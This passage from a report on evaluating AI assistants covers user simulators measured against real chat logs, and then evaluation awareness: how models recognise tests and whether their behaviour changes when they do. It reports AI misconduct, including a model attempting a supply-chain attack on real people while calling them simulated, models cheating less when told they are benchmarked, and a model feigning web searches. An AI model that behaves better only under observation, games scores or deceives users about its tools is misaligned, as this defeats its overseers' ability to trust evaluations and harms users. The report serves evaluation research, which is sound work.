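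### Logs as the yardstick

Comparing simulators with chat logs avoids the circularity, because the people in the logs had their own reasons for writing.

| Study | Human side of the comparison | What those people were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 451 people, 495 conversations | Playing a customer from a written task |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Roughly 340 people, four tasks each | Playing a customer from a written task |
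| Meshi and colleagues | 897 people, 4,146 conversations | Pretending to shop, but to their own taste |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 logged conversations | Using a chatbot for their own purposes |
| Mehri and colleagues | 5,000 logged conversations | Using a chatbot for their own purposes |
| Huang | 1,777 logged conversations | Using a chatbot for their own purposes |

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compared its improved simulator with both people playing shop customers and real WildChat users, using the same model to play the user each time. It scored how closely users' average habits matched on a scale from 0 to 100. Against people playing customers, the simulator scored 76.5, while other people playing customers scored 87.8. Against WildChat users, it scored 49.7, while other WildChat users scored 81.4. The remaining gap was therefore about 11 points with scripted people and 32 with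 real users, though some of that difference may arise because WildChat covers many more subjects. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell humans from simulators, and it rated the simulated WildChat users as just as human as the real ones, so passing for a human is a weaker test than matching what humans typically do.

To give the simulator a goal, researchers have a language model summarise what the real user in a logged conversation was trying to do. The summary may include things the user thought of only in the fifth message, which would make the simulator look decisive from the start. In the comparisons by Liu and by Mehri, the simulators also talked to different assistants from those in the logs, and real users might also have behaved differently with those assistants. Huang avoided this by having the simulator take over at one point in a real conversation, but could then compare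 only one message.

Liu and colleagues chose conversations in which the user had written at least four messages, which excludes people who gave up after one or two. Logs rarely show whether users got what they needed, so these studies compare how people and simulators behave, not how often the assistant succeeds with each.

### What simulators are good enough for

Simulators save a lot of time. Seshadri's participants needed about nine minutes per task. At that rate, testing ten versions of an assistant on 165 tasks, three times each, would take people more than 700 hours. A developer can also rerun the same simulated conversations after every change, but results vary by a few points between runs, so an improvement of one or two points is weak evidence that the assistant got better.

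Language models can also play people who are rare or hard to recruit. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports that one assistant succeeded in 65% of shop tasks with an ordinary simulated customer, but in only 18% on average when the customer was sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. This weakness is worth fixing, but how much it matters depends on how many real customers are like that. If one in twenty were, and the simulated success rates held for real customers, overall success would fall from 65% to about 63%.

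Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic evidence in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*. They used simulated participants to repeat ten published studies of assistants and reproduced the main conclusions. But the models' training data may have included descriptions of those studies or similar ones. Predicting the results of an unpublished study would be a harder test.

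Current evidence justifies using simulators to find faults, which a single conversation can reveal. Simulators are also useful for trying out a scenario before paying people to act in it, and for checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The evidence doesn't support using a simulated success rate to estimate the real one, or a simulated user's rating to measure satisfaction. GPT-5.1 gave Zhou's assistant much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had talked to it did.

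Evaluators often hope that simulators can at least rank assistants correctly. Zhou and Seshadri each tested people with only one assistant, so neither study can show whether they do. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many assistants, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order stays the same. A developer with 20 versions of a tenancy assistant might test the best four from the simulation with real tenants. Including one or two low-ranked versions would help show whether the simulation had ranked a good one too low.

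## When the assistant recognises a test

The Pittsburgh bus service followed the same rules whether a researcher or a passenger was calling. A language model, however, can pick up signs that a conversation is a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently than it would with real users, a scripted evaluation can give the wrong result even when the participants play their roles perfectly.

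### What gives a scenario away

Sam's deposit dispute is suspiciously neat. The sum is exactly £900, every fact supports the same answer, and the one photo that could settle the matter is dated. Dana might also ask, "Who settles the dispute if the landlord won't return the deposit?", which sounds like an exam question. A safety evaluator might have the landlord threaten Sam's life, which could also make the scenario look staged.

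Evidence supports some of these cues. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort tests from real conversations, then read its reasoning. The model relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), describes a spreadsheet task that included a statement that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that people review work in real jobs too. High stakes may also matter. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most extreme scenarios among the main places where the model clearly commented on being tested.

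None of these studies isolated the effect of tidy facts or round numbers, so we can only guess that an assistant is more likely to recognise a test when the scenario uses £900 rather than £873.50.

### Asking a model to spot the tests

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. According to Li and colleagues, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attempt, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Among nine leading models, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

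Li and colleagues tested 12 mostly newer models on 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions, chosen to bring out its best performance. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

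These scores depend on the assistant's replies as well as what the user typed. Li and colleagues took the first messages from real coding sessions and showed them to models with either the original reply or a new one. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 looked the least like tests with the original replies, but the same users' requests looked the most like tests with new ones. An evaluator comparing Dana's conversation with a real tenant's should therefore make sure the same assistant wrote the replies in both.

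Asking the question also primes the model, much as a brief primes Dana. This doesn't distort the score if it raises suspicion equally for every transcript, but it may affect ambiguous transcripts most. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. They also assume that models answer honestly, which they say nobody has tested.

### What models mention unprompted

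Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions testing. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that in 14% of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 48%, it reasoned about how its work would be graded. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of Anthropic's audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models.

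The newest figure is much higher. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The figure applies to AISI's tests, not to everyday conversations, and it doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated.

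These percentages come from different tests, so they can't show how fast awareness is growing. A comparison within one training run is better evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that the rate rose from 2% early in a run to 20.6% late in it.

Mentions of being tested can also increase for reasons other than a change in how a model reasons about tests. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and their phrasing than to a large change in the model's reasoning about tests.

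### Whether the model believes it

A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a scale from "real user" to "evaluator", on which they could place any other prompt.

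In every model, at least one layer separated real WildChat messages from test questions with a score above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model recognised the test. The internal signal barely predicted which outputs did show such a sign, with correlations below 0.19.

So counting how often a model mentions being tested could miss many cases, but the internal signal doesn't prove that the model believes it is being tested. WildChat messages differ from test questions in subject and style as well as purpose, and the model may be responding to subject or style instead. The 0.7 figure is also for each model's best layer, and some layers did worse than chance.

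Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. A transcript scores 6 or more only if the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. This standard is stricter than AISI's, so the 43% and the 96% don't contradict each other. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

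Even a model's own statement that it is in a test is weak evidence of what it believes. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one through software or suppliers that the victims rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning dismisses the situation as a simulation.

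### Whether behaviour changes

To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers need to vary the signs of a test and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding a line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it.

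peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Telling a model that it is being tested also isn't the same as the model working it out. The line might simply have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave well, as a line saying that a client would check the work might have done.

Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signal of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. OpenAI says in a research post that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

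For an evaluator, the error in the result depends on two things:

error from recognition = (share of test conversations the assistant takes for tests − share of real conversations it takes for tests) × change in behaviour when it suspects a test

Suppose an assistant suspects a test in 90% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, and gives good advice 10 percentage points more often when it suspects one. The test will overstate how often it gives good advice by 8.5 points. If suspicion makes no difference to the advice, the error is zero, even if the assistant recognises every test. A recognition rate such as 96% is therefore not enough to tell how misleading a test is.

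A test could also overstate how badly a model behaves in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing it does there has consequences.

### Tests made from real conversations

In late 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed replaying ordinary users' conversations and having another model write the last reply, to avoid artificial scenarios. Williams and colleagues used this kind of replay in a larger study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

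The researchers compared replayed conversations with real ones and with conventional tests, all with GPT-5.2. The table shows how often the model called a conversation a test when asked, how often its reasoning showed awareness of an alignment evaluation, and how often it reasoned about the oversight process.

| Conversations | Called a test when asked | Showed awareness of an alignment evaluation | Reasoned about oversight |
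|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Replayed conversations and real ones looked almost equally realistic. The fourth row also shows that the result depends heavily on the method of measurement. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified every transcript in that row as a test, but its reasoning showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of them.

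The model also mistook about one in 19 real conversations for a test. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, about 98% of those it flagged would be real. An assistant that behaved differently whenever it suspected a test would therefore do so mostly with real users.

The replays were also meant to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about its use of tools. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

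Replay did less well on GPT-5.4, where it was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, so a test can give a bad forecast even if it looks real to the model.

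Conversations in which the assistant uses tools are harder to replay, because the files and services its actions depend on have to be simulated. Williams and colleagues had one language model simulate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff, and had a second model try to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

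### People following a brief

None of these studies measured how often an assistant recognises a test when a person like Dana is typing from a brief. Their test conversations were overwhelmingly automated. Li and colleagues included 20 prompts by crowdworkers trying to make a model misbehave, but counted them as real use.

Dana's typing errors and impatience might make her conversation look more real than a benchmark question. But human-written messages can still look like tests. OpenAI's false alarms came largely from real users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. If Dana copies the tidy wording of her brief, the assistant might take her message for homework too.

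Evaluators could measure whether the assistant recognises a test by having it, instead of human readers, distinguish participants' opening messages from those of real tenants. The assistant would first reply to all the messages, then judge each exchange in a fresh conversation.

The evaluators could then check whether suspicion changes the advice. They would add one of two lines, chosen at random, to each real tenant's message before the assistant answers it. One would say that the conversation is part of an evaluation, and the other would be neutral and about as long. The evaluators would count how often the assistant asks what evidence the tenant has. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, they would need about 390 messages with each line. Participants' messages would be a poor choice because the assistant might already suspect a test. The added line would then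 change nothing, and the evaluators would wrongly conclude that suspicion has no effect.
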